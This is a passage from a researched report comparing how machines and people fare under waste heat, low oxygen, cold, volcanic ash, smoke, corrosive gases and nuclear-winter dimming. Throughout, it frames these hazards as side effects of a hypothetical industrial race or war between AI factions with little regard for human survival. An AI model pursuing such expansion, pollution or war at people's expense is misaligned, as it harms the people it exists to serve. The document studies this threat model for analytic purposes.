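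*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) supports the slower part of this arithmetic. It models Earth-like planets whose energy use grows by about 1% a year, and finds that they could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy comes from the star or from the planet itself. This is consistent with the advantage of ground-level panels, because a thousand years of 1% growth multiplies energy use by about 21,000, to over three times all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Most of that energy would have to come from somewhere other than panels on the ground.

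Physics doesn't rule out a much faster version, but yearly doubling is an extreme assumption. Humanity's energy use has grown by a few per cent a year, and an industry that doubled annually would have to build as much capacity in its eighth year as in all the years before. Growth that fast would require an energy source other than ground-level solar power and a robot industry that could expand with little human help.

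If such growth did happen, sparing people from the heat would mean stopping it early on Earth. Limiting the warming from waste heat to 1 °C would cap energy use on Earth at 30 times today's level. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that cap about three years before it reached the level that causes 10 °C of warming. Further growth would have to take place in space. Redwood Research thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. But it says even a short delay might be too much in an industrial race between AIs that fail to coordinate, since a faction that paused alone would fall behind those that kept building.

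## Do cold, dry and oxygen-free conditions harm computers or help them?

In June 2018 Microsoft sank a steel cylinder full of servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it on the seabed for two years. The cylinder contained dry nitrogen, in which a person would pass out within about 20 seconds. The servers failed at roughly one-eighth the rate of a comparison group in an ordinary data centre on land.

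### Project Natick

The cylinder was 12.2 metres long and 2.8 metres wide, according to Microsoft's *Project Natick*, and lay about 36 metres deep. It held 864 servers in 12 racks, drew 240 kilowatts from the Orkney power grid and released its heat into the sea. No technician could get in, so the operators took broken servers offline instead of repairing them.

DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives a final count of six failures among the 855 servers that Microsoft left unattended under the sea for 25 months and eight days (0.7%), compared with eight among the 135 servers on land (5.9%). ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports eight failures under the sea, but that is probably a mix-up with the land group, because eight failures would make the land failure rate about six times the undersea rate instead of eight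 times.

The difference is almost certainly real, because chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 5,000 trials if the two groups were equally reliable. With only fourteen failures, though, the size of the difference is much less certain, and the true ratio could be anything from just under 3 to nearly 30.

The cause is also uncertain. Microsoft mainly suspected the nitrogen, which corrodes metal less than oxygen does, and the absence of people bumping into components. The cylinder was also drier than a normal server room and had a steadier temperature. All four conditions changed together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Microsoft could have tested the effect of oxygen with a second cylinder filled with dry air, and the effect of visitors with a locked room on land. It sent air samples and failed parts to its headquarters for analysis, but *AI’s land problem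 is pushing data centers into the ocean* (Kshetri, 2026) still calls the explanation a hypothesis.

Microsoft ended the project in 2024. Noelle Walsh, who ran its cloud operations, told DCD that the trial had worked but that she was not building undersea data centres anywhere. Kshetri writes that the company gave no reason, but that outside analysts have suggested two possible reasons: environmental permits and a wish to upgrade hardware faster. If one computer fails in a sealed module, the operator may have to raise the whole module to reach it.

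Chinese companies have continued with the idea. China Daily (2023) describes sealed cabins without oxygen or dust, but it takes its reliability figure from Microsoft, so it adds no independent evidence. A larger centre off Shanghai began operating in May 2026 with a planned capacity of 24 megawatts, a hundred times Natick's, according to China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026). The centre could eventually provide a better test if its operators publish their failure data.

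### How air corrodes a computer

Corrosion usually needs both water and oxygen. In humid air, a film of water too thin to see forms on metal. Metal atoms dissolve into the film at one spot, leaving behind electrons that travel through the metal to another spot, where they react with oxygen and water. Without oxygen, this reaction nearly stops, and without the film, the metal has nothing to dissolve into. Dry nitrogen contains neither oxygen nor water, though dry air might have protected Natick's servers almost as well.

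The best evidence that this matters in practice comes from *Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters* (Manousakis, Sankar and colleagues, 2016), which tracked 1.07 million disks in nine Microsoft data centres for between 18 months and four years. Each year, 1.5 to 2.3% of disks failed at the five dry sites, compared with 3.1 to 5.4% at the four hot and humid sites, which cooled their servers with outside air.

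A disk's moving parts sit in a sealed case, but its control board and connector are exposed to the air. At one humid site, two thirds of the failures involved the control board or connection, twice the share at a hot, dry site. The failure rate at the humid site rose to four or five times its earlier level in the disks' second summer, and technicians found corrosion on the failed disks. The rate had not jumped like this in the first summer, which suggests that damage from damp air accumulates until parts fail.

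Manousakis and colleagues found no evidence that changes in temperature shortened the disks' lives, so steady temperature is a weaker explanation for Natick's result than dryness. But even the worst humid site had only 3.6 times the failure rate of the best dry one, less than half the difference Natick found. The two ratios are only roughly comparable, because Natick counted failed servers rather than disks.

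Many data centres would gain less from nitrogen than Natick's result suggests. *Air Corrosivity in U.S. Outdoor-Air-Cooled Data Centers*, based on a limited sample, concludes that most American operators need not worry about corrosive gases, even when they cool with outside air. Operators can also lower the risk of humidity damage by choosing a dry site, and Scientific American reports that many companies have built in places such as Arizona and the Middle East partly for this reason. People with enough to drink can live safely in the same dry air.

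### Static electricity

One well-known disadvantage of dry air for electronics is that it lets static charge build up. When two materials touch and separate, such as a shoe and a floor, electrons move from one to the other. In humid air, the resulting charge leaks away over damp surfaces. A person usually feels a spark only above about 3,000 volts, but about 100 volts can damage some unprotected chips.

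Manufacturers have long advised against very dry rooms because of the risk of static. Oracle's *Humidity Guidelines* recommends 45 to 50% relative humidity and calls the risk critical below 30%. The standards society ASHRAE later sponsored experiments on static. *Dependence of ESD Charge Voltage on Humidity in Data Centers* (Gao et al., 2015) examined the effect of letting humidity fall from 25% to 8%. A co-founder of ASHRAE's data-centre committee called the difference in static across roughly that range "insignificant" (quoted in Donoghue, 2015).

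Oracle's warning and ASHRAE's result don't necessarily conflict, since the room may already be fairly risky at 25%. But both concern rooms with people in them. *Determination of the Effect of Humidity on the Probability of ESD Failure* (Moradian et al., 2014) estimated the risk from people walking on different floors in different shoes. In related tests, Talebzadeh et al. (2015) measured the highest voltage on a person who had just stood up from a chair. According to Hydeman (2015), the best protection was a strap connecting the person to the ground.

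Static electricity is much less of a problem in a sealed data centre that people have left, because there are no shoes or chairs to generate charge. Moving cables, fast-flowing dust and repair robots can still generate it, but engineers can ground the robots permanently.

Cold weather makes indoor air even drier, because cold air holds very little water. If a data centre takes in saturated air at −20 °C and warms it to 20 °C without adding moisture, the relative humidity falls to about 4%, half the lowest level in the ASHRAE experiments.

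### What cold does to machines

Cold itself is good for most running chips. Electrons move more easily through cold silicon, and transistors leak less current. Hobbyists who compete for speed records cool processors with liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. Manufacturers usually guarantee ordinary chips only down to 0 °C and industrial ones to −40 °C, but many work at much lower temperatures, though some must be warmed before they will start.

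A busy data centre also heats itself. Manousakis and colleagues describe how sites cooled with outside air blow some of their warm exhaust back over the servers in very cold weather. As long as the power stays on, a data centre is easier to run at −40 °C than at 40 °C.

The parts around the chips are more sensitive:

| Part | Effect of cold |
|---|---|
| Lithium-ion battery | Delivers much less energy at −20 °C; charging it below 0 °C can damage it permanently |
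| Fans, motors and joints | Grease stiffens, so they turn slowly or stick |
| Some capacitors in power supplies | The liquid inside thickens, and the supply may not start |
| Diesel fuel | Wax crystals can clog the filter at around −10 °C unless the fuel is a winter grade |
| Solder | Common lead-free solders become brittle at some tens of degrees below zero |

Repeated cooling and warming damages solder more than steady cold does. Boards and chips shrink by different amounts, so each cycle strains the joints between them, and some eventually crack. Pure tin can also turn into a grey powder below about 13 °C, but this often takes years, and small amounts of other metals in the solder usually prevent it.

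Cold would therefore impair an outdoor robot sooner than a server, because the robot depends on its battery and joints and can't idle indoors to stay warm. Engineers can solve most of these problems with heaters and special lubricants, as they do for spacecraft.

The electricity supply can fail in milder cold than this. In February 2021, a cold spell in Texas froze gas wells and power station equipment that their owners had not prepared for winter, and more than 4 million homes and businesses lost electricity. The state counted 246 deaths, most from exposure to cold.

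### How people fare in the cold

People live in much colder places than Texas. Yakutsk, a Siberian city of more than 300,000, has an average January temperature below −35 °C. Its residents survive because of heating and clothing, which both depend on outside supplies.

In still air at −40 °C, a person in indoor clothes loses roughly 500 watts of heat, while hard shivering produces perhaps 350. The 150-watt deficit cools a 70-kilogram body by about 2 °C an hour. Most people lose consciousness when their core temperature falls to about 30 °C, so this person would lose consciousness after around three hours, or sooner in wind. Thick winter clothing cuts the heat loss to under 200 watts, which a person with enough food can replace by moving about.

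Water carries heat away much faster than air does. In water near freezing, an unprotected swimmer typically loses the use of the arms and legs within about ten minutes and consciousness within about an hour. But the cold water helped Natick's cylinder, which had to shed 240 kilowatts of heat.

If the power fails in severe cold, people in a heated town begin to die within hours or days, while the servers in a data centre shut down but stay undamaged until it returns.

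### How little oxygen people can bear

Air is about 21% oxygen. The body responds to the pressure of that oxygen, so breathing air with less oxygen at sea level has much the same effect as being at high altitude. The figures below are approximate and apply to healthy people who have had no time to adapt.

| Oxygen at sea level | Similar altitude | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2,700 m | Faster breathing, and hard work becomes more difficult |
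| 12% | 4,400 m | Poor judgement and coordination |
| 10% | 5,800 m | Confusion, with helplessness after perhaps 20 minutes |
| 7% | 8,300 m | Helplessness within about three minutes, usually followed by death |
| 0% | None | Unconsciousness within about 20 seconds, death within minutes |

People can tolerate considerably less oxygen if they have weeks to adapt. In La Rinconada, a Peruvian gold-mining town at about 5,100 metres, the air gives residents as much oxygen as an 11% mixture would at sea level. A few climbers have reached the top of Everest, where the equivalent is about 7%, without bottled oxygen.

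A chip needs no oxygen. It works in pure nitrogen and in a vacuum, provided something carries away its heat. This is probably the most complete difference between chips and humans, because even a little radiation or heat affects a chip, while a lack of oxygen only reduces corrosion.

### Could the atmosphere lose its oxygen?

Critch's story of automated companies included oxygen among the resources machines might use up. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen.

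Rusting iron is one way to remove it:

4 Fe + 3 O₂ → 2 Fe₂O₃

Rusting takes 2.3 kilograms of iron for each kilogram of oxygen. Halving the oxygen would mean removing 0.6 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of it, which would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of iron. The world makes nearly 2 × 10¹² kilograms of steel a year, so this would take about 700,000 years of steel production at the present rate, and all of that steel would have to rust completely.

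Even this exaggerates the danger, because most iron ore is already iron oxide. Smelting separates the iron from its oxygen, and rusting only takes the same amount back, so the whole process would lower the oxygen in the air only through the coal or gas burned along the way. To remove more, a faction would have to find iron that had combined with less oxygen, which is common in deep rock but much less concentrated than in ore.

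Burning fossil fuels can't remove the atmosphere's oxygen either. The geochemist Wallace Broecker calculated in 1970 that burning all known reserves would use up less than 3% of it. A 3% loss would affect breathing about as much as moving 250 metres uphill. The carbon dioxide from all that fuel would drastically change the climate long before anyone noticed the loss of oxygen.

Even if photosynthesis stopped tonight, people would starve long before they ran out of oxygen. Plants and algae produce nearly all the oxygen in the air, but most of what they produce in a year is used up again when living things breathe or decay. The remaining plants, soils, permafrost and dissolved matter in the sea contain roughly 4,400 billion tonnes of carbon. If all of it decayed, it would use up about 1% of the oxygen in the air. After that, oxygen would be lost mainly to the weathering of rocks, which would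 take millions of years to use up the rest.

Fast industrial growth shortens these times, as it did for waste heat. An industry that doubled its output every year would take about two decades to produce a cumulative total of 700,000 times today's annual steel output. But at that rate, energy use would be enough to warm the planet by 10 °C after eight years, so heat would kill people before the lack of oxygen did.

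AI factions would also gain very little from thinning the air outside. Less than 90 kilograms of nitrogen, sealed in a tube, protected Natick's servers. Filling a building with nitrogen is far cheaper than changing the atmosphere and gives its computers the same benefit.

Buildings filled with nitrogen would be dangerous to enter. Nitrogen has no smell, and the urge to gasp comes mainly from a build-up of carbon dioxide, so a person breathing nitrogen may feel nothing wrong before passing out. The US Chemical Safety Board counted 80 deaths from nitrogen asphyxiation in American workplaces between 1992 and 2002. Some data centres already keep their oxygen near 15% to prevent fires, which healthy staff can tolerate for a while. In pure nitrogen, technicians would need breathing apparatus, which would slow repairs but still allow them, whereas no suit would protect technicians from strong gamma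 rays. People sealed in a shelter can also run short of oxygen, as the crew of Biosphere 2 did, even when the air outside is unchanged.

### Engines need oxygen too

The machines that power computers often tolerate hostile conditions less well than the computers do. A gas-fired plant that supplies 100 megawatts at 40% efficiency consumes about 5 kilograms of methane and 20 kilograms of oxygen a second. About two million people use oxygen at the same rate.

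Fires also go out at oxygen levels that people can survive. A candle goes out at about 16% oxygen, and methane at room temperature stops burning at around 12%. If half the oxygen disappeared from the atmosphere, the remaining air would contain just under 12%. People at sea level would be about as short of oxygen as climbers at 5,500 metres, higher than any permanent town, and many would die. An ordinary gas burner would probably not light. Turbines burn fuel in hot, compressed air, so they might still run for a time, but with less power and less reliably.

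Solar panels, wind turbines, dams and nuclear reactors need no oxygen to generate electricity, but operators usually back them up with engines that do. Caixin Global's *Beneath the sea China tests the future of AI power* (2026) reports that the Shanghai centre gets its power from an offshore wind farm and the grid on land, and keeps diesel generators, which need air, in case both fail. Its servers work underwater, but its power equipment stands on a platform above the surface.

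## What do dust, volcanic ash, smoke and corrosive gases do to machines and to people?

Computers tolerate dirty air far better than lungs do. Laptops have run for days under falling volcanic ash, and computers have kept working in smoke that would kill a person within minutes. But 3 millimetres of damp ash on power lines can cut off the computers' electricity, while most people in the same ashfall get only sore eyes and a cough.

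### Computers under falling ash

Volcanic ash is pulverised rock and glass, coated when fresh with salts and acids from the volcano's gases. Dry ash hardly conducts electricity. When it gets damp, the salts dissolve into ions that carry current, so ash across two contacts can short-circuit them. Ash also clogs fans and vents, which makes a computer overheat. Over months or years, its acids can corrode the metal inside, according to *Advice for Electronics and Computers* (2017).

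Researchers at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand made artificial ash by crushing basalt and soaking it in fluid from a volcano's crater lake. They dropped it on ten old laptops running at full load for 100 to 160 hours, until it lay up to 10 centimetres deep. None failed permanently. Three overheated and shut down, and one of these restarted with a jammed fan and ran for another 32 hours. Some microchips kept working while completely covered in ash. Hard drives survived a day of direct exposure, but only about two minutes without their seals and filters.

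Damp ash did less harm to laptops than expected because it stuck to the outside of the case. Desktop computers had failed in moist ash in an earlier test, probably because their bigger fans and openings let more of it in. A server hall cooled with outside air is more like a desktop than a laptop. The artificial ash also contained less salt than fresh ash does on average, so ash from a real eruption could do more damage to electronics.

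### Computers in smoke

In the 1990s, nuclear power plants were replacing their controls with digital ones. To find out whether these would work during a fire, Sandia National Laboratories burned cable insulation and exposed running equipment to the smoke. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Results and Insights on the Impact of Smoke on Digital Instrumentation* (2001) summarizes five years of these tests.

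Soot is a more immediate threat to electronics than the slow corrosion engineers had mostly worried about. Its charged particles form bridges between contacts and let current leak across. The resistance between neighbouring tracks on a circuit board typically fell from about a trillion ohms when clean to around a million in smoke, and sometimes below a thousand. Many circuits can tolerate that, and ordinary data connectors would have failed only below about 200 ohms. High voltages attract more soot, so a server's power supply may be in more danger than its processor. Between two metal plates at 500 volts, a thick bridge had formed after 12 minutes.

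Korsah, Tanaka and colleagues (1996), in *Environmental Testing of an Experimental Digital Safety Channel*, exposed a whole system of networked computers to smoke from burning cable. The system kept functioning in the thinnest smoke, which came from 3 grams of cable per cubic metre of air, about what a large control-panel fire would produce in a control room. The thickest smoke, from more than 50 times as much cable, did no permanent damage, although it left about 74 times the chloride level at which engineers often recommend cleaning the boards. The weak points were the links between computers, which lost or delayed messages, usually after about an hour.

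Gas samples from Sandia's smoke chambers typically contained about 1% carbon monoxide, enough to kill a person within minutes.

Humidity made a large difference. One type of low-voltage memory chip failed in all four tests with dense smoke, and most memory failures came after the researchers had cleared the smoke and let in humid air. The chips worked again weeks later. Fans made things worse by drawing soot into the case and flinging clumps of it onto the boards. A thin plastic coating protected most circuits well, but in two tests a power supply shared by several boards shorted, apparently through an uncoated board, and the coated boards stopped too.

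These results don't guarantee that a modern server would survive. A later review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that there was still no validated, widely applicable way to ensure that electrical equipment would survive smoke.

### How sulphur gases eat silver and copper

Hydrogen sulphide and some other sulphur gases turn silver and copper into sulphides. On a circuit board, copper sulphide can creep across the surface and connect tracks that should be separate. In tiny components, the silver that carries the current can corrode until the circuit breaks. ASHRAE's *Gaseous and particulate contamination limits for data centers* reports that these were the two most common new kinds of failure when equipment in sulphur-polluted data centres began to break down more often.

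To certify a room, technicians hang strips of copper and silver in it for about a month, then measure the thickness of the corrosion in angstroms (ten-millionths of a millimetre).

| Class | Copper corrosion per month |
|---|---|
| G1, mild | Under 300 angstroms |
| G2, moderate | 300–1,000 |
| G3, harsh | 1,000–2,000 |
| GX, severe | Over 2,000 |

Data centres should stay in G1. ASHRAE (2009) also limited silver corrosion to 300 angstroms a month, while the server maker Supermicro now asks for less than 200 in its *General Data Center Environmental Specifications*. In laboratory tests by ASHRAE (2020), silver kept corroding at a steady rate, while corrosion on copper slowed as the layer thickened, so silver needs the stricter limit. At 21 °C and 50% humidity, copper corroded significantly only when the air contained chlorine. Sulphur dioxide, the main sulphur gas from volcanoes and coal,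 may therefore do little to copper in a cool, fairly dry room.

Evidence from working data centres is more limited. *Qualitative Study of Cumulative Corrosion Damage* examined equipment from a small data centre in an industrial area with G2 air. The paper describes the study as a first attempt to find out how such air affects reliability, which suggests that the official limits are based more on caution than on a known point of failure.

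In a test with much worse air, the New Zealand team put three laptops within 2 metres of gas vents on the volcano White Island for five hours. All three worked normally, and the most exposed one still did 18 months later, although its corrosion had spread. All nine bare circuit boards they tested corroded, and after 26 hours the worst had stopped working completely. The researchers attribute the difference to the laptops' plastic cases, but the boards also spent five times as long in the gas.

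### What the same air does to lungs

Particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres reach deep into the lungs and, over time, cause heart attacks, strokes and lung disease. Sulphur dioxide narrows the airways, which is most dangerous for people with asthma. Crystalline silica, found in rock dust and some volcanic ash, scars the lungs over years.

| Pollutant | Limit for people | Source of limit |
|---|---|---|
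| Fine particles | 15 µg/m³ over a day | World Health Organization |
| Sulphur dioxide | 40 µg/m³ over a day | World Health Organization |
| Crystalline silica | 50 µg/m³ over a working day | US workplace rules |

These limits are far below the doses that kill quickly, and many cities regularly exceed the first limit. The lethal range is hard to determine. In December 1952, five days of smog in London, with well over 1,000 µg/m³ each of smoke and sulphur dioxide, killed thousands of people, but most Londoners survived.

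Miyake Island in Japan allows a rough comparison of the effects on people and electronics. After its volcano erupted in 2000, the air 4 kilometres from the vent averaged 275 parts per billion of sulphur dioxide, or about 720 µg/m³, which is 18 times the guideline. Corrosion completely covered test plates of copper and silver within a month. Japan kept the island's residents away for more than four years, largely because of the gas. The air would have been bad for both people and unprotected electronics, but electronics are easier to enclose.

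### The deaths after Laki

The worst known case of volcanic pollution began in June 1783, when the Laki fissure in Iceland opened. Over eight months it released about 120 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and an acid haze spread across Europe. Iceland's population fell from 49,609 to 40,381 in three years.

Some scientists have blamed the haze for some of the deaths in Iceland. Wieners and Hálfdanarson (2024), in *More poison than words can describe*, checked this against parish registers and found little support for it. The haze was thickest in the summer and autumn of 1783, but fewer Icelanders than usual died that year. The deaths came in 1784 and 1785, mostly from hunger and disease. Wieners and Hálfdanarson conclude that the haze probably directly killed no more than about 200 people in Iceland.

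The Icelanders starved because they lost their animals. The ash carried about 450 milligrams of fluorine for each square metre of land. If all of it had stayed on the grass, a 50-kilogram sheep eating 3 kilograms of hay a day would have swallowed about 675 milligrams of fluorine per kilogram of body weight daily. A daily dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram can kill a sheep within six months. Rain must have washed much of the fluorine off, but the estimated dose was 45 times the lethal one.

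The haze's effect on deaths in England is less clear. About 20,000 more people than usual died there in two waves, in late summer and the following winter. The haze arrived in June, but deaths did not rise until August, whereas in the London smog they rose within a day. The hot July explains about a third of the summer wave, and haze may explain some of the rest. Forecasts for a similar eruption today also vary widely, from 21,000 deaths in England in one model to 772 in the whole United Kingdom in a later one.

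### Masks, filters and sealed halls

A well-fitted mask that stops 95% of particles would reduce 1,000 µg/m³, a level typical of very heavy wildfire smoke, to 50 µg/m³, still over three times the daily guideline. An ordinary dust mask doesn't stop sulphur dioxide or carbon monoxide, and people have to take it off to eat. A room with filtered air works better as long as the power and spare filters last.

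Data centres use similar filters but push much more air through them. A 100-megawatt site cooled with outside air needs nearly 7,000 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 12 °C on its way through. At a dust concentration of 1,000 µg/m³, its filters would collect about 600 kilograms of dust a day, while an unprotected person would inhale about 15 milligrams.

Liquid cooling avoids most of this, because the hall can stay closed and recirculate its air. But the heat still has to leave the building, and ash can clog the radiators outside. During the 2011 eruption of Shinmoe-dake, a Japanese power company blocked the windows of its transformer sheds to keep ash out. When summer came, the sheds overheated, and the company had to reopen the windows and fit filters.

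Still, a closed server hall with clean radiators could run in air that would make a city's residents unhealthy for decades. An industry without human workers would have little reason of its own to remove sulphur from its chimney smoke. It could filter the air in its server halls while people outside breathed the pollution.

### Why damp ash cuts off the power

A power line hangs from its tower on insulators, strings of glass or porcelain discs that keep the current from reaching the ground. A layer of wet ash gives the current a path across their surface. If enough current leaks across, an arc jumps the whole string. This arc, called a flashover, normally trips the circuit breaker and shuts down the line, and its heat sometimes shatters the insulator.

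Wardman, Wilson and colleagues (2012), in *Potential impacts from tephra fall to electric power systems*, reviewed nine eruptions and found that flashover was the most common problem. The ash's moisture mattered more than its depth. Ash from Mount St. Helens fell dry on 18 May 1980 and caused no immediate trouble, but rain in the following week set off many flashovers. Ten days after the eruption, one power company had counted about 50 outages, the longest lasting nearly eight hours. In New Zealand in 1995, about 3 millimetres of wet ash on lines near the volcano Ruapehu disturbed the voltage throughout the North Island.

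The voltage at which ash-covered insulators flash over varies widely in laboratory tests. Three glass insulators under 3 millimetres of wet ash flashed over at a voltage about 30% lower than clean ones, according to USGS's *Insulator flashover across a string of 3 glass insulators*. In *Impact of volcanic ash from Cotopaxi-2015 and Tungurahua-2016 eruptions*, porcelain insulators flashed over at about 31 kilovolts in the mildest of six ash scenarios and at 10 in the worst. Insulators with ash on both sides failed more easily than those with ash only on top, even when the layer was just 1 millimetre thick.

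Wardman and colleagues warn that their field data overstate the risk of failure, because companies report insulators that fail but rarely mention the dozens nearby that keep working. Even so, one failed string of insulators can shut down a power line, and a grid has thousands of these strings outdoors.

Volcanic ash in the river wore the turbines of one New Zealand hydroelectric plant as much in seven months as normal use would in about 15 years. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, workers clean the air filters of the diesel generators every day during and after ashfalls. Wardman and colleagues knew of no damage to gas or steam plants, but thought that blocked air intakes could force such a plant to shut down.

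So machines have the advantage in dirty air as long as they have electricity, but damp ash can cut the power across a whole region at once. Smoke and sulphur gases are much less likely to cause such outages. AI factions that expected ash could add discs to the insulators, coat them with water-repellent silicone, or bury the most important lines. Otherwise somebody has to clean the insulators. After the Ruapehu ashfall, 16 men cleaned 18 towers in a day. Robots could do the same work, but it would expose their joints and cameras to the ash.

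## If sunlight dims, which fails first, harvests or electricity?

Harvests fail first, by a wide margin. In the worst case that climate scientists usually model, soot from cities burned in a war would cut crop production by about 90% within four years. Undamaged power stations would lose perhaps 15% of their output. Solar panels would lose a larger share than any other source of electricity, but still less than crops.

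Soot, ash or dust high in the atmosphere can reduce the sunlight reaching the ground within months, which researchers call an abrupt sunlight reduction. A huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid could cause one, but most of the research is about the kind caused by nuclear war, known as nuclear winter. A war between AI factions that set many cities on fire could have the same effect.

### How soot stays up for years

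Rain removes most smoke from the lower atmosphere in about a week. Nearly all clouds and rain form in the troposphere, the layer that reaches about 7 kilometres at the poles and 20 at the equator. The stratosphere above it is dry, and its air hardly mixes vertically. Soot there can leave only by sinking. In still air at ground level, a particle a thousandth of a millimetre wide sinks just 3 metres a day.

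The heat of a large fire carries smoke upwards, and moisture condensing in the rising column releases more heat, which can lift the smoke several kilometres higher. Dark soot then absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and takes the soot with it. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, describes smoke from Australia's wildfires climbing from 14 to 30 kilometres in this way between January and March 2020.

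Soot high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight before it reaches the ground. The land cools within weeks and the oceans more slowly. Less water evaporates from a cooler surface, so less rain falls. Eos describes a simulation in which soot spread over almost the whole Northern Hemisphere within a week. The simulated world cooled by nearly 10 °C on average, and the growing season shrank by 90% in many temperate regions.

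### How much soot would there be?

That simulation assumed 150 million tonnes of soot, the standard figure for an all-out war between NATO and Russia. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) cites a published range of 20 to 290 million tonnes for such a war, and not all of the soot would reach the stratosphere. The National Academies estimate that about a quarter of the smoke in Australia reached that height, but the margin of error is almost as large as the estimate.

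Scientists mostly agree that a lot of soot at high altitude would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put it there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) explains that researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, generally doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests have shaped their conclusions. That possibility is a reason to check the laboratories' models, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

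How much sunlight dims depends heavily on firestorms, in which many fires merge and suck in air from all sides. Hiroshima burned in a firestorm, while the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area. According to *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, an online discussion of the rival estimates, Los Alamos found firestorms very unlikely even where there was plenty to burn. Livermore did not estimate how likely they were, but found a significant chance that any firestorm would lift soot high. But a 2019 Los Alamos simulation produced a firestorm and still sent little soot into the stratosphere, so the disagreement goes beyond whether firestorms form. Critics reply that the Los Alamos model left out the heat from condensing moisture, without which smoke rises much less.

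The smoke's composition also matters, because black carbon absorbs sunlight strongly. Some simulations of nuclear war assume the smoke is pure black carbon, but the Australian smoke behaved as if it were only about 2.5% black carbon. Cheung and colleagues argue that smoke from burning cities would contain a higher share, because large urban fires run short of oxygen.

They ran their own simulation of what smaller amounts might do, putting 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot into a Canadian climate model not previously used for this purpose. More than two thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and was gone within a year. With 12 million tonnes, the world's surface warmed by about 0.4 °C in the first northern summer before a long cooling set in. Doubling the soot more than tripled the average cooling in years 6 to 15, from 0.17 to 0.62 °C, because the thicker soot heated the air more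 and climbed higher.

The National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not say which camp was right. They recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios through different models. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

### From soot to famine

In 2022 a team led by climate scientists at Rutgers University published the best-known estimate of the famine that would follow. They simulated six wars, which put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They fed the climate model's temperature, rainfall and sunlight at each point on a grid into a model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. They assumed all other crops would fare as these four did on average, and used a separate model for sea fish.

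With 5 million tonnes of soot, crop production fell by 7% over the first five years, a larger drop than in any year since records began in 1961. With 47 million tonnes it fell by up to half, and with 150 million by about 90%. Sea fish catches fell less, but they provide at most a few per cent of people's calories.

The next table covers the second year, once people have eaten the stored food. It assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals.

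| Soot (million tonnes) | Change in the world's food calories | People without food |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | −37% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | −77% | 5.3 billion |

The last column shows how many people would starve if each country gave the rest of its people just enough food to live on. The count is out of 6.7 billion, the 2010 population of the countries in the study.

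In the first row, 255 million people starve because trade halts, even though the world has more food than before now that people eat the animals' grain. The team calculates that ending the food trade would leave about 5% of people without enough to eat even if every harvest were normal. Many of the deaths in the milder cases therefore result from the assumption that governments would stop trading food. If countries shared all food equally, wasted none at home and fed no crops to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, but not with 150 million.

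The study leaves out some factors that would worsen the famine, such as shortages of fuel and fertilizer, and others that would ease it, such as new crop varieties and greenhouses. In 2025, plant scientists at Penn State examined one of each kind for maize. They also found a loss of about 7% with the least soot and about 80% with the most. Damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light and could raise the worst loss to 87%. Switching to varieties that ripen faster in the cold would increase the harvest by about 10% compared with doing nothing.

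In October 2026, Brian Toon, who has studied nuclear winter since the 1980s, gave a lecture on what remains unknown about it. CISAC's announcement, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), says that estimates of the deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth, and that deaths from environmental change are much harder to calculate than deaths from the explosions.

### Power stations under a dim sky

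In *The Impact of Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios on Renewable Energy Production*, Varne, Blouin and colleagues (2024) studied how 150 million tonnes of soot would affect solar and wind power. They looked up the simulated sunlight and wind at existing solar and wind farms. A panel's output is roughly proportional to the light, and a turbine's to the cube of the wind speed, so a 16% drop in wind speed cuts a turbine's power by 41%.

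They consider hydropower, nuclear and geothermal power sturdier but give no figures. The estimates below for those sources are rough and based on how the plants work.

| Source | Share of world electricity | Effect in the first full year |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | About 8% | Falls by 74% |
| Wind | About 8% | Falls by 41% |
| Hydropower | About 14% | Might fall by up to 45% |
| Coal and gas | About 55% | Little change while fuel arrives |
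| Nuclear | About 9% | Little change while fuel arrives |
| Geothermal | Under 1% | Little change |

The figure for hydropower comes from a 2007 simulation in which the same amount of soot cut global rainfall by about 45%. Reservoirs would offset some of the loss at first, and less water would evaporate, but some rivers would freeze. Gas turbines would produce slightly more power in the colder air, but their fuel supply is vulnerable because gas wells can freeze, as they did in Texas in 2021. A nuclear reactor can run for a year or two between refuellings, and a geothermal plant gets its heat from underground.

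The combined losses from solar, wind and hydropower come to about 15% of the world's electricity. Crops do much worse because they need warmth as well as light. A field may produce nothing if it freezes before the grain ripens, while a solar panel with a quarter of its usual light still produces a quarter of its usual power.

Harvests would still suffer more than electricity if the critics are right and there is little soot. In the mildest Rutgers case, sunlight over farmland falls by about 6%. The dimmer light would reduce the world's electricity by roughly half a per cent, while crops would lose 7%.

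Solar farms in most of North America, Europe and northern Asia would keep no more than a fifth of their output, while those in the tropics would keep about 45%. Wind farms would keep about 65% in the north and 40% in the tropics. Both solar and wind would need more than ten years to recover fully. New panels wouldn't help much in the meantime, because under the soot a panel would take three to twelve years to generate as much energy as its manufacture used, up from the normal one to four.

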